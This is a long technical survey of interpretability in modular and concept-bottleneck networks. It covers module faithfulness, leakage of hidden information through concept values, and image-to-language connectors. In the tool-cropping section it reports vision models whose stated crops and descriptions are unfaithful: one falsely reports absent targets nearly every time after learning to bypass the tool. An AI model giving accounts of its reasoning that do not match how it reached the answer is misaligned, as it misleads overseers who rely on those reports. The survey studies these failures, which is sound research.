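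The design of the count module matters too. The most flexible version weights each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds them up and feeds the total to a small network. Because this version receives information about the picture itself, it can learn to do some of the finding and filtering. In one case, find produced meaningless probabilities for most boxes, yet count returned the correct number, three.

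The simplest version adds the probabilities. If the total is too low, only the earlier modules can raise it, so the training signal goes to the modules that should change. But addition counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a 5 percent probability each add up to one dog even when the image has none. A third version, with fewer than 300 weights, learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, also without using visual features.

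Dividing a network into parts does little by itself to make the parts specialize. In the simple networks studied in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), modules took on separate functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

### Checking each output against the module's name

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation. They judge this by comparing each module's outputs with those a person would expect. They supplied the correct programs, so errors in translating a sentence into a program didn't affect the score.

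The image experiments used NLVR2, a data set in which each sentence describes a pair of photographs correctly or incorrectly. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A module's selection of a box counted as correct if the module gave the box a probability above 0.5 and the box overlapped enough with an expert's box. The faithfulness score is an F1, which combines the precision and recall of the selected boxes. It can't exceed 0.89 because the detector fails to propose some of the correct boxes.

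| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count by addition | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count that discounts overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, other words blanked out | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, find and filter pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The pretraining used simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", with labels for the boxes that the find and filter modules should select. Together, all the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised faithfulness from 0.11 to about half the maximum. When the researchers stopped penalizing selected boxes that partly overlapped the right object, faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.62.

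A low score doesn't always mean that a module's work has moved elsewhere. In the best network, "find" scored 0.71 on average for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which suggests that the module attempts its task but often fails on rare objects. "Relocate", which should move from an object to something like its tongue, scored 0.27 in the flexible network and 0.21 in the best one, but its boxes are small and hard to draw.

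For text, Subramanian and colleagues labelled the correct output of every module for 215 questions from DROP, a set of questions about written passages. Each module spreads probability over the words of the passage. Its error is the sum of −log(p) over the correct phrases, where p is the probability it assigns to each phrase. With one correct phrase, the error is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

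Training on final answers and some example programs gave an average error of 11.2 and a task F1 of 65.3. The researchers then added a loss term that trained the modules for finding numbers and dates to match outputs that simple rules had extracted from the text. The average error fell to 6.5, and the task F1 was 65.7. Modules without their own targets also improved. For example, the find module's error fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

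The choice of modules also affects the result. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, find should pass all the touchdowns to a sorting module, which picks the longest. Without a sorting module, find has to pick the longest itself. Subramanian and colleagues report an error of 8.4 without sorting and comparison modules, which they describe as a deterioration. That is true only if the smaller network also had the extra loss term, because the full network's error was 6.5 with that term and 11.2 without it. In networks trained without example programs, removing a module that skips the program and reads the answer straight from the passage reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the task F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

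None of these scores involves an intervention, so a correct output from find doesn't prove that count relied on it. This matters most for the flexible count, because the other two versions get no visual features and have to work from the probabilities. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of faithfulness, which also requires a model's behaviour to change when the visual evidence changes.

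### Do faithful modules generalize better?

A network might cope better with new combinations of steps if each module did its own job. Subramanian and colleagues found this on text. When they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on questions about minimums and "less than", supervising the module outputs raised the task F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

Three of the image networks were tested on programs that differed from their training programs in one of three ways. The test programs were longer, had several filters instead of at most one, or contained a pair of modules that had never occurred together in training. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

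The text result may be due more to the supervision than to faithfulness itself. Once a module has learned to find the numbers in a passage, the minimum module can work from its output, even if training never included a minimum. On images, the flexible count module may be less affected by errors from earlier modules because it can use the image again.

### What people made of the outputs

Two years earlier, in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), Hu, Andreas and colleagues asked people how well they understood such a network. Their network answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. It runs every module at every step and averages the results with learned weights, so it can learn which modules to use without example programs.

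Volunteers saw which words and image regions the network highlighted at each step, and rated the reasoning from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, they guessed from the same displays whether the hidden final answer was right. Half the answers were right, so random guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. For comparison, the researchers included MAC, a network that works in steps but has no named modules.

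| Network | Clarity | Correct guesses (%) | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, with example programs | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Modules, without example programs | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found both modular networks much clearer than MAC, but they couldn't predict failures reliably better than chance with the clearest one. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network imitated the example programs without solving the problems that way. People predicted failures better than chance only with the network trained without example programs, and the margin of error for that result overlaps with MAC's.

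Volunteers could give these judgements even if the modules were unfaithful. If find returns only the black dog and filter leaves it unchanged, a volunteer sees the black dog correctly highlighted at the step called "filter[black]". The volunteer would notice the problem only by checking whether find had also selected the brown dog. Even then, the display doesn't show whether a later module recomputed something from the image. Unfaithful outputs can also help people predict failures, because a network that highlights an empty patch of floor is probably more likely to be wrong, whichever module is at fault. The two studies also used different networks and images, so the volunteers' ratings don't contradict the low faithfulness scores.

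### Training against a fixed function

An engineer can also prevent the receiver from taking over work by making it an ordinary computer program. For example, a network could answer "Is 7.5 greater than 8.2?" by extracting the two numbers and the comparison and passing them to a calculator. But many such programs provide no derivatives, so backpropagation can't pass through them.

In *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019) propose Estimate and Replace, a method for training a neural network to use an existing program. They train a second network, the estimator, to imitate the program, using the program's outputs as labels. They then connect the first network to the estimator and train the first network on the final answers by backpropagating through the estimator. After training, they replace the estimator with the real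 program.

The estimator has to keep learning during the second stage. On questions about tables, such as which countries won more than seven gold medals, freezing it before that stage gave 17 percent accuracy. Training both networks together from the start gave 69 percent, because the first network initially sent the program meaningless inputs. Training the estimator first and then both networks together gave 98 percent.

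In another experiment, the network saw ten handwritten digits and learned only from their sum, yet it identified 98.6 percent of individual digits correctly. Few other codes would produce correct sums, because the same weights read every image, replacing a 3 with a 4 must raise the total by one, and ten 3s must add up to 30. In a third experiment, the program looked up digits in a table. When Jacovi and colleagues replaced the table with a random one, the network still got 95 to 97 percent of answers right without retraining. The accuracy of the estimator, which had learned the old table, fell to about 10 percent, the level of guessing.

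Not every function constrains its inputs this tightly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports "red light" for both will always stop correctly. If engineers then add a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car could drive at a pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to check whether different inputs to the function would give the same answers throughout training. Jacovi and colleagues also limited their method to tasks that need only one external function.

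### Tools that stay fixed while the model changes

More recent systems use fixed tools on a larger scale. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes successors to neural module networks, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a program that calls pretrained vision models. According to the survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025), visible intermediate outputs expose a model's decision path and make targeted debugging possible. Since nobody retrains the tools, they can't take over one another's work, though training can still change the model that calls them.

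Some models learn by reinforcement to crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer a question about it. Anyone can look at the crop, but it may have nothing to do with the answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used another AI model to judge whether the crops showed the object the question was about. They did for 57 percent of the correct answers from a model called DeepEyes and 43 percent of those from one called Pixel-Reasoner. The paper's own model, also called CodeV, gets a reward for useful crops as well as for correct answers, and its share was about 1.3 to 2 times that of the other models that regularly used the cropping tool.

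In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's first image crop with one that either showed the target or didn't, then checked what the model wrote next.

| Model | Reports an absent target (%) | Denies a visible target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
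| FaithTwI (their own model) | 2.2 | 8.7 |

CodeV's result shows that rewarding a model for choosing the right crop doesn't ensure that it will describe the crop correctly. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent on one test of small details, while its rate of false reports of the target rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. The model had learned to answer without relying on the crop, much as the find module can learn to do the filter module's job. Access to the tool improved the accuracy of the first three models by at most 3 points, and sometimes reduced it.

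Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to use a crop if it can answer without one. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained this way often skipped its tools or answered before using them. Adding a simple bonus for calling a tool isn't enough, because it only increases the number of calls, according to *FaithEyes* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues instead train on questions that the current model answers better with the correct crop than with the whole picture alone, and update the selection as the model improves. They also reward the model for answering without the tool when it can do so reliably. The resulting model scored 77.3 percent with the tool and 71.5 percent without it on a test with very large images, so the crops contribute. But before this stage, the model had also imitated 1,000 worked examples, including some where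 the first crop missed the target. False reports rose to 96.3 percent when the researchers left out these examples, but only to 7.4 percent when they instead left out the question selection and the reward. Most of the improvement in the swap test therefore seems to come from directly showing the model how to respond to a crop.

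## Concept bottlenecks that carry more than their labels say

Modules such as "find" and "filter" could end up doing something other than what their names describe, because training usually scored only the final answer. Training a concept bottleneck model also uses a correct value for every number in the interface. The sender predicts a list of concepts from a picture, such as "bone spurs" or "black wing", that people chose beforehand. The receiver predicts the answer from this list alone. If a radiologist sees that the model has labeled a smudge as a bone spur, she can change that entry, and the receiver then recalculates the diagnosis.

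A concept bottleneck has a predefined interface with labels that anyone can read, but training can still encode information in the numbers beyond what the labels describe. Researchers call this leakage.

### Three ways to train the two networks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up this older idea and showed that almost any network can be turned into such a model. Engineers resize one layer so that it has one number per concept, and add a loss that compares those numbers with human labels. Write h for the sender, g for the receiver, c for the true concepts and y for the right answer. L_c and L_y are the losses for the concepts and the answer. The two networks can then be trained in three ways:

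Independent: h minimizes L_c(h(x), c), and g minimizes L_y(g(c), y)
Sequential: h is the same, and g minimizes L_y(g(h(x)), y)
Joint: h and g together minimize L_y(g(h(x)), y) + λ·L_c(h(x), c)

In independent training, the receiver learns from the concept labels and is given the sender's predictions only after training. In sequential training, the sender is trained first, and the receiver learns from its predictions. In joint training, the two are trained together, and the weight λ determines how much concept errors count. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network.

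Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists assess. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
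| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 (with a probe) |

The knee errors are root mean square errors. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two methods lost, and it predicted the concepts slightly more accurately. Linear probes on the network without concepts recovered the attributes much less reliably. The bottleneck also helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The species error was 62.7 percent for the ordinary network and 48.2 percent for the joint model.

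To simulate corrections, they replaced predicted concepts with the stored labels. Correcting two concepts cut the error on x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification improved too, although a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, where one group might be all the wing colours. The independent model benefited most in both tasks, as one would expect, since its receiver was trained on true values. But an x-ray model trained jointly with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 became slightly less accurate when its concepts were replaced with the true ones.

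### How a decimal can name a species

Suppose crows and ravens have the same concept labels, including "black wing". The sender scores "black wing" at 0.91 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both scores round to yes, so an engineer who checks the concepts finds no mistakes. Yet a receiver that treats anything above 0.95 as a raven can tell the two species apart every time.

Joint training strongly favours this code. The usual concept loss is −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. It is 0.094 for the crow and 0.010 for the raven, or 0.052 on average. Scoring both birds at 0.99 would lower the average to 0.010, so the code adds 0.042 to the concept loss, which is then multiplied by λ. Without the code, the receiver can do no better than give each species a probability of one half, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the task loss. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues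 used for birds, the code lowers the task loss by more than 1,600 times as much as it raises the weighted concept loss. λ would have to exceed about 16 before the code increased the total loss, and a smaller gap, such as 0.98 against 0.99, would add even less to the concept loss. The faint patterns that carried a photograph inside a map worked on the same principle.

The code also makes corrections unreliable. If the sender wrongly scores a crow's wing at 0.40, a birdwatcher will correct the entry to 1. The receiver will then answer "raven" instead of "crow", because 1 is above 0.95.

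### One concept that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of channel in the x-ray models. They trained models whose interface held only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a receiver that got the true label for the same concept. A single true label gives fairly little information about the grade, and the receivers with true labels had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true label and 0.44 with the joint model's value. A single number, nominally about one feature of the knee, therefore carried most of the joint model's information about the grade. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the receivers with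 true labels.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, deliberately chose concepts that were useless for the task. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained neither digit. The correct value for both concepts was always "no", but the sender's unrounded scores still helped to predict the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the idea with data sets whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to around 0.5, as expected for uninformative concepts, with rounded ones.

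Another problem is that a model may not predict a concept from the part of the image the concept names. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird models and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and that the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise reports that models predicted attributes such as bill length without needing the relevant part of the image, although the map for a dagger-shaped bill roughly matched where a person would look.

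Saliency maps can mislead, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may not suit concepts well. Still, the way the birds were labelled could plausibly explain the result. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the noisy annotations by giving every photograph of a species the same attributes. A sender could therefore score "black wing" correctly by recognising the species from its head and recalling its usual wing colour. Such a concept could be accurate, with no code hidden in its decimals, and still be wrong for a crow with white wings.

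### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect the crow and raven code, so Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed measures based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the uncertainty to begin with. If ĉᵢ is the predicted value of concept i and cᵢ the true one, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

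CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y)).

The score is how much more information the prediction gives about the answer than the label does, divided by the answer's entropy, H(y). With equally many crows and ravens, H(y) is one bit. The true label is "yes" for both species, so it gives no information about the species, while the decimals give the full bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum, although concept accuracy is 100 percent.

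Interconcept leakage is extra information that one concept's value carries about another's:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are often related. Black wings and black tails tend to occur together, so even a perfect score for the wing helps predict the tail's color.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate both kinds with artificial data in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the answer is "yes" in three cases out of four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The answer is certain if the first concept is true and depends entirely on the second concept otherwise. Knowing the first concept therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and removes 0.31 bits, or 38 percent. If the predicted value of the first concept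 removes more than 38 percent of the uncertainty, the excess is leakage.

They compared three models on data of this kind. In one, they trained the networks independently and rounded the concepts to 0 or 1 before passing them on. Its scores for the first concept mostly lay near 0 and 1, as they should. In a joint model with λ = 1, these scores also varied with the second concept and with the answer. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled that of the answers more than that of the first concept. Yet with a cut-off at 0.5, the λ = 1 model had practically the same concept accuracy as the rounded one. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, accuracy rose steadily in the rounded model, and the joint models did worse the more they leaked.

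In an experiment with pictures of three-dimensional shapes, two joint models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both scored 100 percent on the concepts and on the task. When all the concept values were replaced with the true ones, the first still scored 100 percent on the task, but the second scored about 33 percent. Every concept value had already rounded to the correct label, so the replacement removed only the decimals.

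### How well the scores predict failed corrections

Parisini and colleagues then trained dozens of joint models on each of eight data sets, six of them artificial and the others showing birds and skin lesions. For each model, they calculated how far its accuracy with fully corrected concepts fell short of that of a receiver trained on true concepts. Across the data sets, the correlation between this shortfall and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and for interconcept leakage it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, was less closely correlated with the shortfall than concepts-task leakage was on all eight, and had no correlation with it on skin lesions. Concepts-task leakage also had its weakest correlation, 0.49, on skin lesions. That accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so an engineer building a medical system would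 still need to test the corrections directly.

A low λ, as the crow and raven example would suggest, was one of several design choices that increased leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often hurt training. On one of the artificial data sets, only three of five models with λ = 10 got above 90 percent on the task.

Leakage also depends on the format of the numbers. Many models pass on log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. This turns the crow's 0.91 into 2.3 and the raven's 0.99 into 4.6, a difference that a receiver can detect much more easily. Models that passed on log-odds leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, even at their best λ.

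Leakage also increased when the list of concepts left out something the task required. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the hypothetical example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so training may encode that information in an entry such as "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the receiver uses.

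A receiver that is too simple has a similar effect. Engineers like linear receivers because each concept has one visible weight, but some answers depend on combinations of concepts that a linear function can't represent. The sender then has to do that part of the calculation, like the modules that took over one another's work. It passes on the result inside the concept values, whose labels stay the same. When the task was nonlinear, concept values leaked more information with linear receivers in 7 of 9 comparisons.

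### Rounding to yes or no, and what it costs

Independent training with rounded concepts blocks leakage at both the sender and the receiver. The sender is trained without the final answer, so it isn't rewarded for encoding species in its scores. The receiver learns only from labels of 0 and 1, and rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.99 into 1, so it can't use the difference between them. In tests on several data sets, Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models.

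Both measures are needed. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. For example, a jointly trained sender that can output only 0 or 1 could get an unimportant attribute wrong to mark one species. Making the concept values uncorrelated didn't solve the problem either, because each value could still encode several concepts.

Training the networks independently and rounding the concept values reduces accuracy. Even without rounding, the independent bird model of Koh and colleagues misidentified 24.0 percent of birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint one. Rounding also discards uncertainty, because the receiver gets the same value for a wing that is black with a probability of 0.51 as for one at 0.99. And if crows and ravens have identical entries, no receiver limited to those entries can tell them apart. When Parisini and colleagues kept only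 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a receiver given the true values for those 22 was 83.6 percent accurate, down from 100 percent with the full list.

Some remedies leave the concept values unrounded. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that limits how much information the concept values keep about the image. Accuracy then rose steadily as the researchers corrected successive groups of concepts, whereas the accuracy of joint models without the penalty dipped partway through. Concept embedding models instead let each concept carry more information.

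### Two vectors for every concept

A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The receiver gets the mixture

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Random corrections during training teach the receiver to respond to them. Only p has a label, and the vectors depend on the image, so the "present" vector for "black wing" can differ between a crow and a raven. Correcting p doesn't remove this difference.

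These models are often as accurate as networks without concepts, and Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is the reason. Across their models, task accuracy rose with the amount of information about the answer in the vectors, but not with concept accuracy. In earlier tests on bird images, removing up to 90 percent of the concepts barely changed the accuracy. Stronger supervision of p made the vectors carry more information about other concepts, whereas ordinary concept bottlenecks would leak less.

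They also found that corrections can succeed for the wrong reason. On two of the five data sets, a concept's "present" vector contained more information about the answer than its "absent" vector. If the sender has recognised a raven, for example, it can store "raven" in the "present" vector for "black wing" and little in the "absent" one. Setting "black wing" to 1 then improves the answer, but mainly because it retrieves the species the sender had already identified. A successful correction therefore doesn't prove that the receiver used the fact the person supplied.

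### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it. It argues that concept lists are normally incomplete outside test data, because annotating every picture is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. A model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" can't do so from pure versions of the other concepts. It must either get the missing information from elsewhere or often give wrong answers, and studies of users suggest that people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

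Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the inventors of concept embedding models, therefore separates benign leakage from the harmful kind. Split each concept's representation into a part that changes when someone corrects it and a remainder R. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
Localization: I(Y; corrected part of concept i | everything else passed on) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other true concepts)

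Here Y is the answer, X is the image, C is the true concepts, and the bar means "given". In the bird example, ravens have wedge-shaped tails, but tail shape isn't on the list. Sufficiency requires the remainder to contain the tail's shape, or whatever else in the picture separates the species. Localization requires the useful information about wing colour to be in the part that a birdwatcher can change.

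Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both sufficiency and localization by adding the loss that the receiver would incur if every listed concept had its true value and the remainder still came from the image. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising the information that sufficiency refers to. Localization has no such proof, but the suggested reason to expect it is that training favours simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same fact elsewhere.

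The main test was identifying birds, with only 22 attributes as concepts. A hybrid model passed the receiver 500 unlabelled numbers alongside these concepts. With the new loss term, it identified 73.3 percent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well (AUROC of 93.7 and 93.9 percent). Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid model, and after several corrections it did better than the independent model with all 22 corrected. Without the new loss term, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections.

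Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the receivers' weights. For each species, the five largest weights in the hybrid and independent models had 4.31 entries in common on average, even though the hybrid model had 522 weights per species. The average overlap was 4.45 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting point, and 2.01 for a hybrid model without the new term.

This is good evidence that the receiver uses the named concepts in much the same way in both models, but weaker evidence about how the hybrid model reaches its answers. The comparison of the top five weights leaves out hundreds of small weights on unlabelled numbers, which can add up to more than five large ones. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that these small weights matter a great deal, and a birdwatcher who reads the 22 concepts learns nothing about that part of the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies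 that a model without leakage would be wrong more often and would explain no more, since its list of concepts is just as incomplete.

### When someone corrects only a few entries

The new loss term concerns a model whose concepts have all been corrected, but a busy radiologist will probably check only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined what happens when only some concepts are corrected in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

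They prove that the two conditions don't guarantee helpful corrections. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes, correcting the concepts can raise the expected squared error by any chosen amount. This can happen because the remainder stays fixed when a person changes a concept. Suppose a receiver adds an entry for bone spurs to an unlabelled number to get the severity of a patient's arthritis, which is 2. Both numbers should be 1, but the sender regularly gives 0 for bone spurs, and training has raised the unlabelled number to 2 to compensate. The sum is correct. When the radiologist changes the entry to 1, the model returns 3. The proof uses a different case, but there too the correction moves the error elsewhere instead of removing it.

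Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 attributes from a version of the bird data with labels for each image. They trained hybrid models on each list and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved models trained with the loss term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, but made models without it worse. In 91.2 percent of the orders, though, the model's loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

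That figure overstates the problem. Each order passes through 49 partly corrected states, and a single slight deterioration is enough for the order to count. On average, the worst deterioration raised the task loss by 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase that full correction caused in the models without the term. The corrections were also random, while a person would choose the entries that looked wrong. Still, the result shows that training a model for full correction does not ensure that it will respond well to each correction along the way.

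Verghese and colleagues add a further penalty during training. They sample partly corrected lists, correct one more concept in each, and penalise any increase in the loss. The penalty can change the receiver and the unlabelled numbers but not the concept predictions, so the model can't lower it by making its concepts less accurate. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4 percent and the average worst deterioration to 0.0004. Accuracy was 78.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for models with neither addition.

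Harm was more common when the list left out more of what the task required, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. But leakage isn't the only possible cause. Even with a complete list, if someone changes "black wing" to yes and leaves "black tail" at no, the receiver may get a combination that never appeared in its training.

### Two meanings of interpretable

The dispute is partly about what "interpretable" means. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to the values of meaningful concepts. The hybrid model fails this test by design, because two birds with the same values for all 22 concepts can get different answers, and the concepts don't explain why. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that claims about interpretability can't be tested without an agreed measure, and relies on existing measures of whether the concepts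 are accurate, whether correcting them improves the answer, and whether the receiver gives them sensible weights. By those measures, a well-trained leaky model did at least as well as one without leakage.

The experiments with partial corrections count against the second position by its own standard, since they show corrections failing in models trained to respond to them. They don't support a return to strict bottlenecks in every case, because a better loss removed much of the harm and kept the accuracy. The stricter definition matters most to someone who has to justify a particular decision, such as a doctor explaining a treatment. Knowing that the concepts are accurate and usually correctable isn't enough to justify the decision if the information that determined it was in the unlabelled numbers.

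### Concepts that a language model chooses

Researchers have tried to avoid manual annotation by having large pretrained models supply the concepts. A language model first lists features that might help with the task, such as "hooked beak" for identifying birds. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into comparable vectors, then scores how well each phrase fits the image. Engineers train a receiver on those scores.

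This is sequential training with unrounded values, so Parisini and colleagues expect the familiar kind of leakage. The image vector contains far more than the listed features, and each score is a projection of that vector in one direction. A score for "hooked beak" may therefore vary with the species or the background for reasons unrelated to beaks, and the receiver can learn to use that variation. Parisini and colleagues did not measure how much leakage occurs, which is difficult because there are usually no true labels to compare the scores with. They suggest running these models on data sets that people have already annotated.

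Espinosa Zarlenga adds that such lists are still incomplete. In the evaluations published with them, these models tend to be less accurate than networks without concepts. The method also depends on features that someone can put into words and that the pretrained model can recognise, and the features in a specialised kind of scan may meet neither condition.

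## Image encoders connected to language models

A concept bottleneck reduces a picture to a list of scores, whereas a vision-language model passes vectors representing the picture to a language model already trained on human text. People could use the language model's vocabulary to interpret those vectors, but only if they resemble the vectors the model uses for words.

### From patches to text

LLaVA 1.5 is a popular open vision-language model. Its image encoder, taken from CLIP, divides a picture into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the connector then converts each vector to the length the language model uses (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*).

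The language model looks up each text token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. The patch vectors skip this lookup and go in front of the vectors for the user's question. Each layer of the language model updates every vector using the vectors before it in the sequence. After the last layer, an output layer turns the last vector in the sequence into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

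Engineers often train the system on captioned pictures, using a loss that falls as the system assigns higher probabilities to the caption's words. Backpropagation carries the error through the language model to the connector, even when the language model's weights stay fixed.

The designs differ in what they train besides the connector. *Frozen*, from Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues' *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), trains an image encoder to work with an unchanged language model. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) freezes both the image encoder and the language model and trains only linear layers between them. Other systems train the language model along with the connector, or train everything. The Qwen2-VL team, for instance, trained both the image encoder and the language model during some stages.

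### One matrix between two frozen networks

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested how simple the connector can be. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a six-billion-weight language model trained only on text, and trained a single matrix on captions to connect them. They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language supervision.

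| Image encoder | Earlier training | Caption score | Right animal named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 43.9 | 59 |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures with class labels | 28.5 | 43 |
| BEIT | Pictures only | 18.9 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4 |

BEIT's captions often named a similar but wrong animal. Its caption score, which rewards informative words that also occur in people's captions, rose to 45.3 when Merullo and colleagues trained it further on class labels. Linear probes also recovered fine categories less well from the original BEIT than from the other two trained encoders, so the errors probably arose partly because its vectors lacked some of this information, and not only because of the matrix.

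Training more of the system brought little benefit. With CLIP, a version that also tuned the encoder and added trainable layers to GPT-J scored lower on captioning than the frozen pair (38.7 against 43.9), but slightly higher on question answering after four examples (41.5 against 40.3 percent). However, all the models trained for only 15,000 steps, and larger systems might gain more from joint training.

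### Three ways to look up a patch

A person can't read a patch vector directly, but researchers can look for the words whose vectors are closest to it. Suppose the connector turns a patch showing part of a white plate into (3, 4), a vector of two numbers instead of the usual thousands.

The simplest method compares the patch's vector with every entry in the embedding matrix and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the patch's vector is (3, 4) and the entry for "plate" is (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0, and the method fails to identify the plate.

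The logit lens uses the output layer instead. It takes the patch's vector after any chosen layer and calculates the scores that the output layer would give if that layer were the last. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes out the next step, which converts scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(score of the word) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words.

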